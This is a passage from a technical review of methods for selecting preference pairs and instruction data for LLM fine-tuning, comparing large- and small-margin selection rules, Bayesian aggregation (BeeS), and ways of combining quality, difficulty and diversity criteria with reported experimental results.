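The two low-variance groups both have small margins, but their results differ by 20 points with Llama and SimPO, so answer quality must account for most of that gap. With Mistral, the choice of group made almost no difference. On a smaller dataset of human-labelled pairs, all the subsets scored between 4.2 and 5.0.

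The experiments reuse labels the datasets already had, so they test which pairs to choose but not how much money this saves. Lee and colleagues estimate that a human label costs about $0.67 and a GPT-4o reference answer half a cent. At those prices, scoring 60,000 prompts and labelling a third of them would cost about $13,700, compared with $40,200 for labelling them all.

### Why label noise could favour large margins

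Deng and colleagues' argument for large margins starts from a simple reward model in which an output's reward is a weighted sum of its features, with true weights ω\*. If a pair's true margin is m, the annotator, who may be a person or another model, acts on m + ζ, where ζ is random error. The probability of the correct label is the average of σ(m + ζ) over the possible errors, where σ is the logistic function. For positive margins, σ flattens as it rises, so an error that lowers the margin reduces the probability by more than an equal error in the other direction increases it. The average is therefore below σ(m).

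Suppose that the true margin is 2 and the error is +2 or −2 with equal chance. Without error, the correct output would win 88% of the time. With error, it wins σ(4) = 98% of the time when the error is +2 and σ(0) = 50% when it is −2, or 74% on average. A reward model that fits these labels will learn a margin of 1.05, about half the true one. Over a whole dataset, the learned weights shrink towards zero. If the error were infinitely large, the labels would be random and the best weights would be zero.

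Large margins shrink by a smaller fraction. With a true margin of 6 and the same error, the inferred margin is 4.7, a loss of 22% instead of 47%. Training on the pairs with the largest margins also inflates the weights, because a developer sees only the noisy margin, and the largest noisy margins tend to be those with positive errors. Deng and colleagues propose that this inflation offsets the shrinkage.

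They do not show that the two effects cancel, and shrinkage may matter less than it seems. If noise shrinks every weight by the same factor, the reward model still ranks all outputs in the same order. In DPO, this shrinkage would keep the model closer to its reference, and lowering β would correct for that. Noise does lasting damage when it changes the relative sizes of the weights. The argument also assumes that errors are random. If a reward model systematically overrates long answers, the pairs with the largest external margins may be those where this bias is strongest.

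Deng and colleagues acknowledge that inflation is also risky. If a model can order every selected pair correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by scaling up the weights without limit, so it needs regularisation or early stopping. They ran into this when they trained two instruction-tuned models on 6,000 large-margin pairs with β = 0.01. The models sometimes produced repeated or garbled text, and their win rates dropped by more than 10 points. For the Mistral model, the log-probability of preferred outputs fell from about −400 to −1,400, while that of rejected outputs fell from −600 to −4,600. The implicit margin therefore grew to about 3,000 even though the preferred outputs became far less likely. Lowering the learning rate or training for a single epoch prevented the problem.

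### Training on each part of the range

Deng and colleagues then compared parts of the range directly. From each of three datasets they took 2,000 pairs with the most positive margins, 2,000 with margins between −1 and 1, and 2,000 with the most negative margins, after removing outliers. The datasets were UltraFeedback, TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) and HH (Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness). They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each subset with DPO and had GPT-4 judge the answers:

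| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 2,000 | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| External margin, most positive | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| External margin, near zero | 42.00 | 76.50 | 73.29 |
| External margin, most negative | 22.00 | 69.75 | 25.84 |
| Implicit margin, most positive | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 43.00 | 81.25 | 77.14 |
| Implicit margin, most negative | 19.75 | 32.00 | 37.02 |
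| Full data | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

Pairs with the most negative margins did worse than random pairs in all six comparisons, often much worse. Pairs with margins near zero also did worse in all six, though some of those gaps are small enough to be due to chance. TL;DR and HH each have 400 test prompts, so the standard error is up to 2.5 points, and each result comes from a single run.

Pairs with the largest positive margins were less reliable than the shrinkage argument would suggest. Selecting pairs with large external margins helped on TL;DR and UltraFeedback but not on HH, perhaps because the reward model had seen little data like it. Selecting pairs with large implicit margins helped on HH and UltraFeedback but scored almost 16 points below random selection on TL;DR. On TL;DR, pairs from both ends of the implicit ranking did worse than pairs from the middle, so extreme margins there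 may indicate something other than label quality. One possible explanation, which Deng and colleagues did not test, is a large difference in length, because the implicit margin is a sum over tokens and GPT-4's instructions called for precise and concise summaries.

They also tried the difference between the two outputs' IFD scores. Pairs with a difference near zero did better than random selection on HH (90.00) and worse on TL;DR (41.25). Training on the pairs with the largest positive differences produced a model that won only 1.75% of the time on TL;DR. No single margin was reliable on all three datasets, so they combined the external and implicit margins.

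### The case for small margins

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* argues for the opposite rule. Its main argument concerns the size of the DPO gradient. For a pair with implicit margin m, this is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\lVert \nabla m \rVert,$$

where ∇m is the gradient of the margin with respect to the model's parameters. Because the weight σ(−βm) is close to zero for large margins, the paper concludes that pairs with margins near zero provide the strongest learning signal.

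A second argument uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If p = σ(βm) is the model's probability that the label is right, the entropy is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). It is highest at p = 0.5, where the margin is zero.

The two arguments do not recommend the same pairs:

| Margin × β | Gradient weight | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
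| −3 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

Entropy peaks at a margin of zero, but the gradient weight keeps rising towards 1 as the margin becomes more negative. The paper gives this limit in one equation but has the weight peaking at a margin of zero in another. It reconciles the two by assuming that well-labelled data has no negative margins, in which case a margin of zero does give the largest weight.

But the selection rule does not enforce the assumption. It ranks pairs by signed margin and keeps the lowest. If a pool contains pairs with negative margins, the rule takes those first, starting with those the selector model most confidently orders opposite to their labels. Suppose the selector orders 80% of a pool's pairs in line with their labels. The other 20% have negative margins, so a 10% budget would contain only such pairs. The paper does not report the actual share of pairs with negative margins. Ranking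 by signed margin matches the gradient weight, even for the negative margins that the argument had excluded. The entropy argument would require ranking by absolute margin.

Another difficulty is that the weight depends on the target model's margin, while the ranking uses a different model's margin. At the start of DPO, all pairs have a weight of 0.5, regardless of the selector's scores. The factor ‖∇m‖ differs between pairs from the start, but the margin does not measure it.

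High entropy also does not guarantee that a label is informative. If two answers are equally good, a well-trained model will give each a 50% probability of being preferred, and the label will be close to random. Uncertainty is worth reducing only when the model has not learned which answer is better, and a margin near zero does not distinguish that case from a true tie.

### Results with a tenth of the pairs

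The rule worked fairly well in the paper's experiments, whatever the faults of the argument for it. The researchers scored the pairs in four pools with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already gone through several rounds of DPO, and kept the lowest-scoring 10% of each pool. One pool, SHP, has 385,000 human preferences, and the other three have 61,000 to 100,000 synthetic ones. They then trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 2B, and separately trained Tülu 3's supervised 8-billion-parameter model with DPO. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for the reward models and length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates for the DPO models.

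| Pool | Reward model: lowest 10% | Random 10% | Full data | DPO: lowest 10% | Random 10% | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

Selection beat random choice in all eight comparisons. With DPO the leads were only 0.9 to 1.3 points, about the size of the standard error on 805 prompts, so the consistency across pools is better evidence than any one result. Selection did less well against the full data. The paper says that the selected subsets beat the full data in more than 67.5% of cases, but in its reward-model table they do so on 11 of 20 scores, and the full data has the higher total on three of the four pools. The reward model's accuracy suffered most on reasoning,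 where on Skywork it was 61.4% with the selected pairs and 83.5% with all of them.

The pairs with the very lowest margins may have reduced accuracy. On SHP, accuracy was 70.6% with the lowest-margin 10% of pairs but 62.8% with the lowest 5%. Too little data is unlikely to be the cause, since 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and fewer than 8,000 selected pairs from Skywork gave 75.9%. More plausibly, many of the lowest-margin pairs are mislabeled, and adding the next 5% reduced their share.

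Replacing the selector with a Gemma 2 or Tülu 3 model lowered accuracy on Skywork by about a point, but it remained well above random selection. The selected responses were longer than average, and taking the longest pairs gave 73.0%, so length could account for about a quarter of the 4-point lead over random. Selection saved less time than one would expect from the budget, because each pair needs four forward passes before selection. Scoring the pool, selecting and training took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for training on everything.

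### Too hard, or mislabelled?

Gao and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about difficult pairs, arguing that some are beyond a model's capacity and that training on them makes the model worse. They first showed that difficulty is a stable property. They recorded when each of 300 test pairs reached a small positive scaled margin and stayed above it, and the order was much the same across 40 training runs with four kinds of model.

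Their method, Selective DPO, estimates difficulty without tracking every training step. They split the pool in half at random, train a model on each half, and use each model to score the other half. They do this for three random splits and average each pair's three DPO losses. They then keep the half of the pairs with the lowest average loss, which is close to keeping the half with the largest implicit margins, because the loss falls as the margin rises. The final model trains on these pairs from easiest to most difficult, though shuffling them works about as well. The method improves quality, but it does not save compute, because training the six scoring models takes as much compute as three epochs on the whole pool.

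On UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1% with DPO on the full data to 27.1% with Selective DPO, and Llama-3-8B's rose from 18.2% to 24.9%. The raw win rates rose more, by 16 and 10 points, and Gao and colleagues say the method tends to favour long answers. They took the ordinary DPO figures from an earlier paper and did not compare against training on a random half of the data. In separate experiments with matched settings, four models trained on two datasets all did better without the difficult pairs.

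They give two pieces of evidence that wrong labels are not the main problem. First, flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not restore performance. But flipping them all would help only if most were wrong. If 30% were wrong, it would leave 70% wrong. Second, they used a reward model, ArmoRM, to flip only the labels it scored as mistaken, and this raised the length-controlled win rates by less than a point. This is better evidence, though it relies on the reward model to find the errors.

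Their own examples of the hardest pairs look like labelling errors. One prompt asks for punctuation in a short line of text. The rejected answer supplies it, while the preferred one adds a long paragraph about the coast of North America. In another pair, the rejected answer is the correct single word, and the preferred one is gushing chatter that chooses none of the options. Among the easiest pairs, such chatter is always on the rejected side. Pairs about 60% of the way up the ranking are labelled correctly, but they involve adding large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino.

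The evidence for a capacity limit comes from Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes, trained on a set of 7,000 pairs. Keeping about 64% of the data worked best for the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 71% for the 7-billion one and 81% for the 14-billion one. This fits the idea that larger models can learn from harder pairs. A simpler explanation could also fit, which is that larger models rank mislabelled pairs last more reliably, so more of the good pairs come before them.

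Deng and colleagues' training curves are also evidence against the capacity explanation. When they trained on only the pairs with the most negative margins, the loss fell as fast as it did on the most positive pairs, while it stayed high on pairs with margins near zero. The model could learn the negative pairs easily, but they taught it to prefer worse answers. Capacity may still explain why pairs near zero are hard to learn, and Selective DPO removes many negative and near-zero pairs.

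Dropping difficult pairs lowered scores in mathematics. Mistral-7B scored 30.4 on GSM8k after DPO on the full data, but 14.5 after Selective DPO on half of it. With 60% of the data, it scored 28.6. Gao and colleagues attribute Mistral's drop to the loss of mathematical pairs and the model's tendency to give correct answers in the wrong format. The other three models lost between 0.8 and 6 points.

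### Large external margin, small implicit margin

*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* tries to reconcile the two camps by using both margins in one score. Because a fully trained model's implicit margin would equal the external one, the gap between them shows how far the model still has to go on a pair. The paper calls its score alignment potential:

$$M_{AP} = |r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)| - |\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)|.$$

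Here r is the reward model's score and r̂ is the model's implicit reward. A pair scores highly if its two outputs have clearly different values of r but similar values of r̂. The constant β inside r̂ sets the balance between these two criteria, and developers have to tune it. As β approaches zero, the pairs with the largest external margins rank highest. When β is very large, the pairs with the smallest absolute implicit margins do.

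The absolute values guard against wrong labels. In one pair from the paper's data, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 above the right one, while the model to be trained favoured the right answer by 5.5. A signed score would be 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the average for that score, and the pair would rank near the top. With absolute values, the score is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often in the top tenth of pairs by M_AP than in the pairs chosen by the signed score. However, M_AP would be just as low if the reward model were right and the model to be trained were confidently wrong, and training has the most to correct in such pairs.

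The rules differ most clearly on four kinds of pair. The numbers for the last one are those of the real example, and the others are invented:

| External margin | Implicit margin | M_AP | Rule that ranks this pair first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | Highest M_AP |
| 6.5 | 6.0 | 0.5 | Largest external margin, largest implicit margin |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Smallest absolute implicit margin |
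| 6.2 | −5.5 | 0.7 | Lowest signed implicit margin |

The researchers kept the top 40% of about 60,000 pairs and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it with SimPO. M_AP beat random selection by 2.5 and 6.2 points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard. Selecting pairs by largest external margin or by smallest absolute implicit margin also improved results, but by less. The methods ranked in the same order with a different reward model and with DPO in place of SimPO.

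The paper proves that always training on the pair with the largest gap reaches a given accuracy in less than half the steps that random sampling needs. The proof assumes a separate parameter for every output and exact preference probabilities with no wrong labels, and it uses the size of the gap, not M_AP. It therefore supports the basic idea but not the absolute values, which are meant to handle noise.

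The researchers also used M_AP to choose among new pairs that the models had generated. Starting from 10,000 prompts, they added 10,000 more, which were either generated and selected by M_AP, generated and selected by external margin, or taken from UltraFeedback. With SimPO, Llama's length-controlled win rate was 43.8% with the M_AP selection, 41.1% with the external-margin selection and 35.8% with the extra UltraFeedback prompts. With DPO, the rates were 42.8%, 40.0% and 42.7%, so M_AP did about as well as adding more of the original prompts.

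### What the differences between the experiments explain

The studies vary in almost every respect that could affect the answer:

| Work | Pairs kept | Selector model | Target model | Budget | Lead in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Largest implicit margins | Llama 3B, trained on 2,000 pairs from the pool | Llama 3B | 2–3% | −15.8 to 8.0 over random |
| Gao and colleagues | Lowest loss (large implicit margins) | Copies of the target, trained on half the pool | 7–9B models | 50% | 6.7 and 12.0 over full data |
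| *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* | Lowest signed implicit margins | Llama 8B, already aligned on other data | Tülu 3 8B | 10% | 0.9 to 1.3 over random |
| *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* | Large external, small implicit margins | The target, before preference training | 8B and 9B models | 40% | 2.5 and 6.2 over random |
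| Lee and colleagues | Small external margins, good answers | GPT-4o reference answers | 7B and 8B models | 33% | −0.2 to 20.3 over random |

Some of the disagreement is only about how "margin" is defined. The M_AP experiments score the pool before training, when DPO's implicit margins are all zero, so they use SimPO's average log-probability per token instead. By that definition, a small margin means the model is about equally likely to write either answer. By Deng and colleagues' definition, it means training on 2,000 pairs changed the two answers' log-probabilities by similar amounts. A pair can have a small margin by one definition and a large one by the other, so one paper's finding that small margins help does not contradict the other's finding that they don't.

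What a small external margin means also depends on the source of the labels. In the M_AP experiments, the same reward model labelled the pairs and supplied the external margins, so no margin could be negative, and a small one meant that the two responses scored almost equally. Deng and colleagues scored existing labels with a separate reward model, so the pairs with their lowest external margins are those in which the model scored the rejected response above the preferred one. Removing such pairs can improve the data simply by removing labelling errors.

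Different budgets explain another part of the disagreement. Keeping half the pool mainly tests which pairs to leave out, whereas keeping 3% tests which pairs are best. Selective DPO's results show that the pool is better without its hardest half, but not that the easiest pairs are the most useful. Gao and colleagues found that keeping too small a share of easy pairs also hurt performance. When the researchers behind the lowest-margin rule ran Selective DPO at a budget of 10%, it tied with random selection on SHP and did worse than random on the other three pools. This may not be a fair test, since they describe the method as using reward-model uncertainty, which is not how Gao and colleagues rank pairs. Still, Zhang and colleagues found that pairs of middling influence train the best models, which also suggests that the easiest pairs are not enough.

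None of this resolves the sharpest conflict, which is over the pairs with the lowest margins. In Deng and colleagues' experiment on UltraFeedback, training on the 2,000 pairs with the most negative implicit margins gave a win rate of 37%, compared with 83% for random pairs. In the other experiment, the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins, about 6,100, did slightly better than random pairs. The selector models may explain the difference. Deng and colleagues' selector learned from the pool's own labels, so the pairs where it most confidently disagrees with the label are those that contradict the rest of the pool. The other selector had learned its preferences elsewhere, so its disagreements with UltraFeedback's labels could reflect different preferences as often as errors. This explanation is conjecture, because no one has used both selectors to choose data for the same target model.

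The strongest evidence is against keeping pairs that have strongly negative margins under a model trained on the same pool. These pairs did serious harm in the region test, and the examples in Gao and colleagues' paper show why. It is much less clear whether large or small positive margins are better. Deng and colleagues' near-zero group mixed slightly positive and slightly negative pairs, so it does not show the effect of training only on pairs with small positive margins. The Qwen models did best when trained on 64 to 81% of the pairs, which suggests that many pairs with moderate margins are still worth training on if the budget allows.

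## How are several criteria combined into one selection?

A method that uses several criteria has to turn them into one decision about each example. The criteria are usually on different scales. A reward model's margins might run from −20 to 20, quality ratings from 1 to 5, and distances between embeddings from 0 to 1. Criteria can also conflict, as quality and diversity do when the best-written examples in a pool all cover the same topic. The rule for combining them determines how much each criterion counts and whether a high score on one can make up for a low score on another.

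### Sums and products

The simplest rule is a weighted sum of the scores, as in FiFA, a method for selecting image preference pairs. The scores need a common scale first, or the criterion with the widest range will dominate the sum. One option is to rescale each criterion's scores so that the lowest in the pool becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, but then a single outlier can squeeze the rest together. If one score is 95 and the others lie between −5 and 5, the others end up between 0 and 0.1.

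In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) select from a pool of preference pairs, each labelled on one aspect of quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. They train a small reward model for each aspect and use it to score the pairs labelled on other aspects. To limit the effect of outliers, they divide the score margins by a chosen quantile of their absolute values and clip the results to between −1 and 1. They then add up each pair's scaled margins on the aspects it was not labelled for, and keep the pairs with the largest totals.

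Summing the criteria lets a high score on one offset a low score on another. A pair with scaled margins of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.2 totals 1.5, so it ranks above a pair with margins of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, which totals 1.3, even though one aspect of the first pair contradicts its label. The sum therefore favours pairs on which the aspects agree overall, but it doesn't exclude every pair with a conflict.

Selection still worked well on conflicting data. At a conflict level of 10%, Llama 3.1 8B had a length-controlled win rate of 26.1% on AlpacaEval when trained on the selected 30% of UltraFeedback, compared with 21.1% for all the pairs and 19.6% for a random 30%. When the researchers raised the conflict level to 30%, the win rate for all the pairs fell to 16.4%, but the selected pairs still gave 24.7%. They also tried keeping every pair and giving conflicting ones less weight in the loss. At 10% conflict,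 this gave 24.7%, close to the 26.1% from selection, but it took 42 GPU-hours instead of 19.

A sum also requires deciding whether a high value of each criterion is good or bad. Alignment potential, the score from *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, is lower for pairs with a large implicit margin. Deng and colleagues score a pair higher when its implicit margin is large and positive, because they treat this as evidence that the label is right. A pair with large positive margins of both kinds would rank near the top under their rule and near the middle or bottom under alignment potential.

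Multiplying scores, rather than adding them, makes it harder for a high score on one criterion to compensate for a low score on another. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 have a larger sum than two scores of 0.5, but a smaller product (0.18 against 0.25). *D3* uses a product in its difficulty score, which is high only if a token has a high loss and the model's prediction has low entropy. Products don't need common units, because doubling every value of one criterion doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the ranking does depend on where each scale starts. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings of 5 and 1 multiply to 5 and beat two ratings of 2, which multiply to 4. If the same scale ran from 0 to 4, the products would be 0 and 1, reversing the order.

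### Filters and bands

Successive filters avoid the problem of scale by applying a separate threshold to each criterion. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of a family of Japanese language models built their preference data this way. They sampled four responses to each prompt, scored them with a judge model, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. For helpfulness, they kept a pair only if the top score was above 6 and the gap was at least 2. For safety, the top score had to be above 3 and the gap at least 1. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. Failing any one test excludes a pair, so a pair with a length ratio of 1.6 is dropped even if the gap in quality is very large.

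With fixed thresholds, the order of the filters affects only the compute, so it makes sense to start with the filters that need the least. When each filter keeps a set number of examples, the order can also change which examples are selected. For example, keeping the 50 most difficult of 100 examples and then the 10 best-written of those can give a different subset from filtering by writing quality first.

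DataMaster, the agent described in *Agentic Instruction Data Selection*, filters examples by topic, then by simple characteristics such as length, then by how informative they are for the target model, and finally by quality. It scores informativeness as a weighted sum of four measures, including the model's loss and entropy. The agent sets the weights itself, giving loss more weight for tasks that depend on knowledge than for reasoning tasks.

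DataMaster beat random selection in all 18 single-domain settings, by 3.5 to 9.9 points. In a separate test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on data from two mathematics pools and two programming pools, adding the last three stages one at a time. Of the 18 benchmark results, 16 were highest with all three stages, and the other two were highest without the quality stage. These results support using several filters, but the test didn't compare weights chosen by a language model with fixed ones.

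Other methods keep only the examples that fall within a chosen band on every criterion. LossDiff-IRM, for example, keeps those in the middle of two rankings. Using percentiles puts the scores on the same scale, but the developer can't directly set the number of examples kept, because it depends on how much the bands overlap. If two bands each contain 80% of the pool, their overlap can be anywhere from 60% to 80% of the pool.

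### BeeS: combining margins as probabilities

Deng and colleagues calculate two margins for every pair in the pool: an implicit one from a small model trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs, and an external one from a separate reward model. Their method, BeeS (Bayesian Aggregation for Preference Data Selection), combines the two, treating each as evidence about whether the pair's label is correct.

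To put the margins on the same scale, they clip each to a range from L to U and convert it to a number between 0 and 1:

$$p_i = \frac{\mathrm{clip}(m_i, L, U) - L}{U - L}.$$

They set L to −2 for both margins. U depends on the data, and they choose it so that only a few extreme pairs reach it. They then combine the numbers by

$$P = \frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i + \prod_i (1-p_i)}, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \log\frac{P}{1-P} = \sum_i \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i},$$

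and keep the pairs with the highest P. The second form shows that the rule adds log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the label is right divided by the probability that it is wrong.

Suppose that U is 8 for both margins. Pair A has margins of 7.5 and 1, which become 0.95 and 0.3. Pair B has two margins of 5, which both become 0.7. For pair A, the product of the probabilities is 0.285 and the product of their complements is 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035, so P = 0.285/0.320, or about 0.89. For pair B, P = 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. Other rules would put pair B first:

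| Rule | Pair A (0.95 and 0.3) | Pair B (0.7 and 0.7) | Preferred pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.25 | 1.40 | B |
| Product | 0.285 | 0.49 | B |
| Both at least 0.5 | Rejected | Kept | B |
| BeeS | 0.89 | 0.84 | A |

BeeS is strict about strongly negative margins, but not about merely small ones. Log-odds fall steeply near 0, and a margin of −2 or less becomes exactly 0, which normally makes P zero whatever the other margin is. Log-odds rise just as steeply near 1, so one very high value can outweigh a fairly low one. As the example shows, BeeS therefore doesn't always lower the priority of a pair with a low margin from either source, although Deng and colleagues describe it as strict in this way. They also say that the selection should exclude pairs with negative margins.

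This behaviour comes from the linear conversion, not from Bayesian aggregation itself. If they had used the Bradley–Terry formula and set each probability to σ(m), its log-odds would be m, and the rule would rank pairs by the sum of their margins. The linear conversion also means that p is not a true probability. With U at 8, a margin of 0 becomes 0.2, though equal scores should give 0.5, and only a margin of 3 gives 0.5. They say they use this approximation because most datasets lack the well-defined labels needed to estimate the probabilities properly.

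The formula assumes that the sources are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the label is right, one margin gives no further information about the other. If two identical reward models both give 0.7, the combined probability should still be 0.7, but the formula gives 0.84. Sources that share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, would cause similar double counting. The weak correlation between the external and implicit margins makes this less worrying, though it doesn't establish independence. If both margins were good guides to whether labels are right, they should correlate for that reason alone.

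The formula also fails when one source gives exactly 0 and the other exactly 1, because it divides 0 by 0. This happens when a pair's margin is −2 or less from one source and at or above the upper limit from the other. An implementation has to handle this case separately or keep the values slightly away from 0 and 1.

### What BeeS adds to a single margin

Deng and colleagues tested BeeS with 6,000 pairs, about a tenth of each pool, on base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. One pool was UltraFeedback. The other, Llama-UltraFeedback, is a variant whose pairs come from the instruction-tuned model's own responses. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the baseline is GPT-4 Turbo, were:

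| Training pairs | UltraFeedback, base | UltraFeedback, instruct | Llama-UltraFeedback, base | Llama-UltraFeedback, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.3 | 22.7 | 11.6 | 31.5 |
| Largest external margins | 16.6 | 26.3 | 21.1 | 35.1 |
| Largest implicit margins | 19.3 | 29.7 | 18.9 | 33.7 |
| BeeS | 19.5 | 30.0 | 21.7 | 36.4 |
| Full data | 17.3 | 28.6 | 19.9 | 32.3 |

BeeS beat the full data by 1.4 to 4.1 points, and by 3.6 to 4.0 points in raw win rate. Its lead over the better of the two single margins was only 0.2 to 1.3 points, which could easily be chance, since the researchers didn't repeat the runs. But the implicit margin did better on UltraFeedback, and the external margin did better on Llama-UltraFeedback. A developer who doesn't know in advance which to trust could combine them to avoid choosing the worse one.

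The combination made a much bigger difference on TL;DR. With 2,000 pairs, BeeS had a win rate of 83%, compared with 66% for selecting pairs by the largest external margins alone. Adding the implicit margin helped even though selecting by that margin alone had done worse than random selection. Perhaps it removed pairs with bad labels that the external margin had missed.

BeeS also did well with other models. Training on 6,000 selected pairs instead of the full data raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate from 18.0% to 26.0% and Qwen 2.5 7B's from 39.7% to 46.2%. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate barely changed (50.0% to 50.2%), although the raw win rate rose by 3 points. These comparisons don't include random subsets, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the choice of pairs.

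In the experiments with iterative DPO, the model generated new training pairs in each round. For each of 20,000 prompts, it wrote five responses, and a reward model picked the pair with the widest margin. The standard method trained on all 20,000 pairs, and BeeS kept 5,000. After three rounds, BeeS had raised the base model's length-controlled win rate from 29.0 to 32.3% and the instruction-tuned model's from 44.5 to 48.5%. The raw win rates rose from 30.9 to 33.9% and from 53.1 to 55.0%. (The paper's introduction swaps the labels of the two final rates for the instruction-tuned model.) The answers were slightly shorter with BeeS, so length doesn't explain the gains. However, these experiments also lack a comparison with a random 5,000 pairs per round, so training on fewer pairs may have been enough to help.

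Selecting a quarter of the pairs saves much less than three-quarters of the time, because the model still has to generate responses to every prompt and those responses still have to be scored. On four A100 GPUs, generation took about 1.5 hours per round and scoring about 2 hours. Deng and colleagues report 9 hours for two epochs on all of UltraFeedback, which suggests that training would take about 3 hours on 20,000 pairs and 45 minutes on 5,000. BeeS would then cut a round from about 6.5 hours to a little over 4, not counting the time to compute implicit margins.

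### Ranking first, diversity second

None of the rules so far deals with redundancy, because each scores an example independently of what is already in the subset. DEITA, from *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, ranks examples by complexity and quality, then applies its distance filter. The developer sets the filter's threshold in units of distance and doesn't have to convert them into points of quality, but the threshold still involves a trade-off. If it is too low, near-copies get in, and if it is too high, the method has to take examples from far down the ranking to fill the budget.

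The DEITA paper tested the criteria separately by selecting 6,000 examples from each of two pools. It measured the results on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers out of 10. On the better pool, complexity, quality and diversity all did about equally well (6.27, 6.19 and 6.17), compared with 5.8 for random selection. On the weaker pool, quality scored 5.67 and complexity 5.57, but diversity only 4.68. The random baseline for that pool was 4.93 in the quality and complexity comparisons but 4.34 in the diversity comparison, so diversity's gain of 0.34 may be noise. Spreading a subset evenly over a poor pool also doesn't filter out the bad examples.

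*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) scores each example by how much it reduces the difficulty of other instructions when it appears in the prompt as a demonstration, and applies a diversity constraint during selection. Models trained on the 10% of the data it selected matched or beat strong baselines and models trained on the full pool. The method worked best when both the selected examples and the instructions used to test them were diverse.

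Another approach builds quality into the measure of coverage. *H-MSAE* (2026) gives high-quality examples more weight and reduces the credit for covering the same concept again. The paper compared subsets of 50,000 examples by their average DEITA quality score and their effective rank, which measures how many directions the embeddings spread over. Random selection gave fairly broad coverage but lower quality. MIG, an earlier method, selected better examples than random selection did, but they were more concentrated in the embedding space. H-MSAE scored highest on both measures.

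### Data-DPO: learning what the model picks up quickly

*Data-DPO* selects examples for supervised fine-tuning, despite its name. It trains a selector to predict which examples the target model will learn fastest. The method clusters the pool and takes a spread-out 5% of each cluster as a test set. In each of 16 rounds, it draws a batch of 1,024 examples from this set, trains the target model on the batch for one step, records every example's loss before and after, and discards the updated model. An example's gain is the logarithm of the ratio of its old loss to its new loss.

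The method standardises these gains within each batch, then forms pairs of examples in which the one with the larger gain is preferred. A small network then learns to score examples from their embeddings. The paper derives the network's loss from DPO, but with a uniform reference the reference terms cancel, leaving the ordinary reward-model loss. The trained network can score the whole pool without running the target model again.

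The final rule scores each example by the unweighted sum of three numbers between 0 and 1. The first is the network's score, standardised over the pool and passed through the logistic function. The second is another model's quality rating from 1 to 5, converted to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The third is diversity, calculated as 1 minus the cosine similarity to the nearest example already chosen, with negative similarities counted as 0. The method adds the example with the highest total, updates the diversity scores and repeats.

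The researchers tested each part on Vision-Flan, a set of 186,000 instructions about images, with a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model and a 10% budget. Results are percentages of full-data performance:

| Criteria | Result |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 95.3 |
| Learned preference | 92.3 |
| Learned preference and quality | 93.3 |
| Learned preference and diversity | 99.3 |
| Quality and diversity | 100.2 |
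| All three | 102.6 |

On its own, the learned preference did worse than random selection. The researchers suggest that it concentrates on examples that are easy to learn. The formula makes this more likely because it measures relative change. An example whose loss falls from 0.2 to 0.1 has a gain of 0.69, while one whose loss falls from 2.0 to 1.6 has a gain of only 0.22. The score also measures how quickly the model learns an example, not whether learning it improves anything else.

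Adding diversity helped most, raising the result from 93.3 to 102.6 when the other two criteria were already in use. Adding the learned preference to quality and diversity raised the result by 2.4 points. Using a different model for the quality ratings (100.5) or the embeddings (100.4) changed the result by about as much, so the gain is weak evidence that the learned preference was worth the extra computation. The whole method took 19 GPU-hours on a second dataset.

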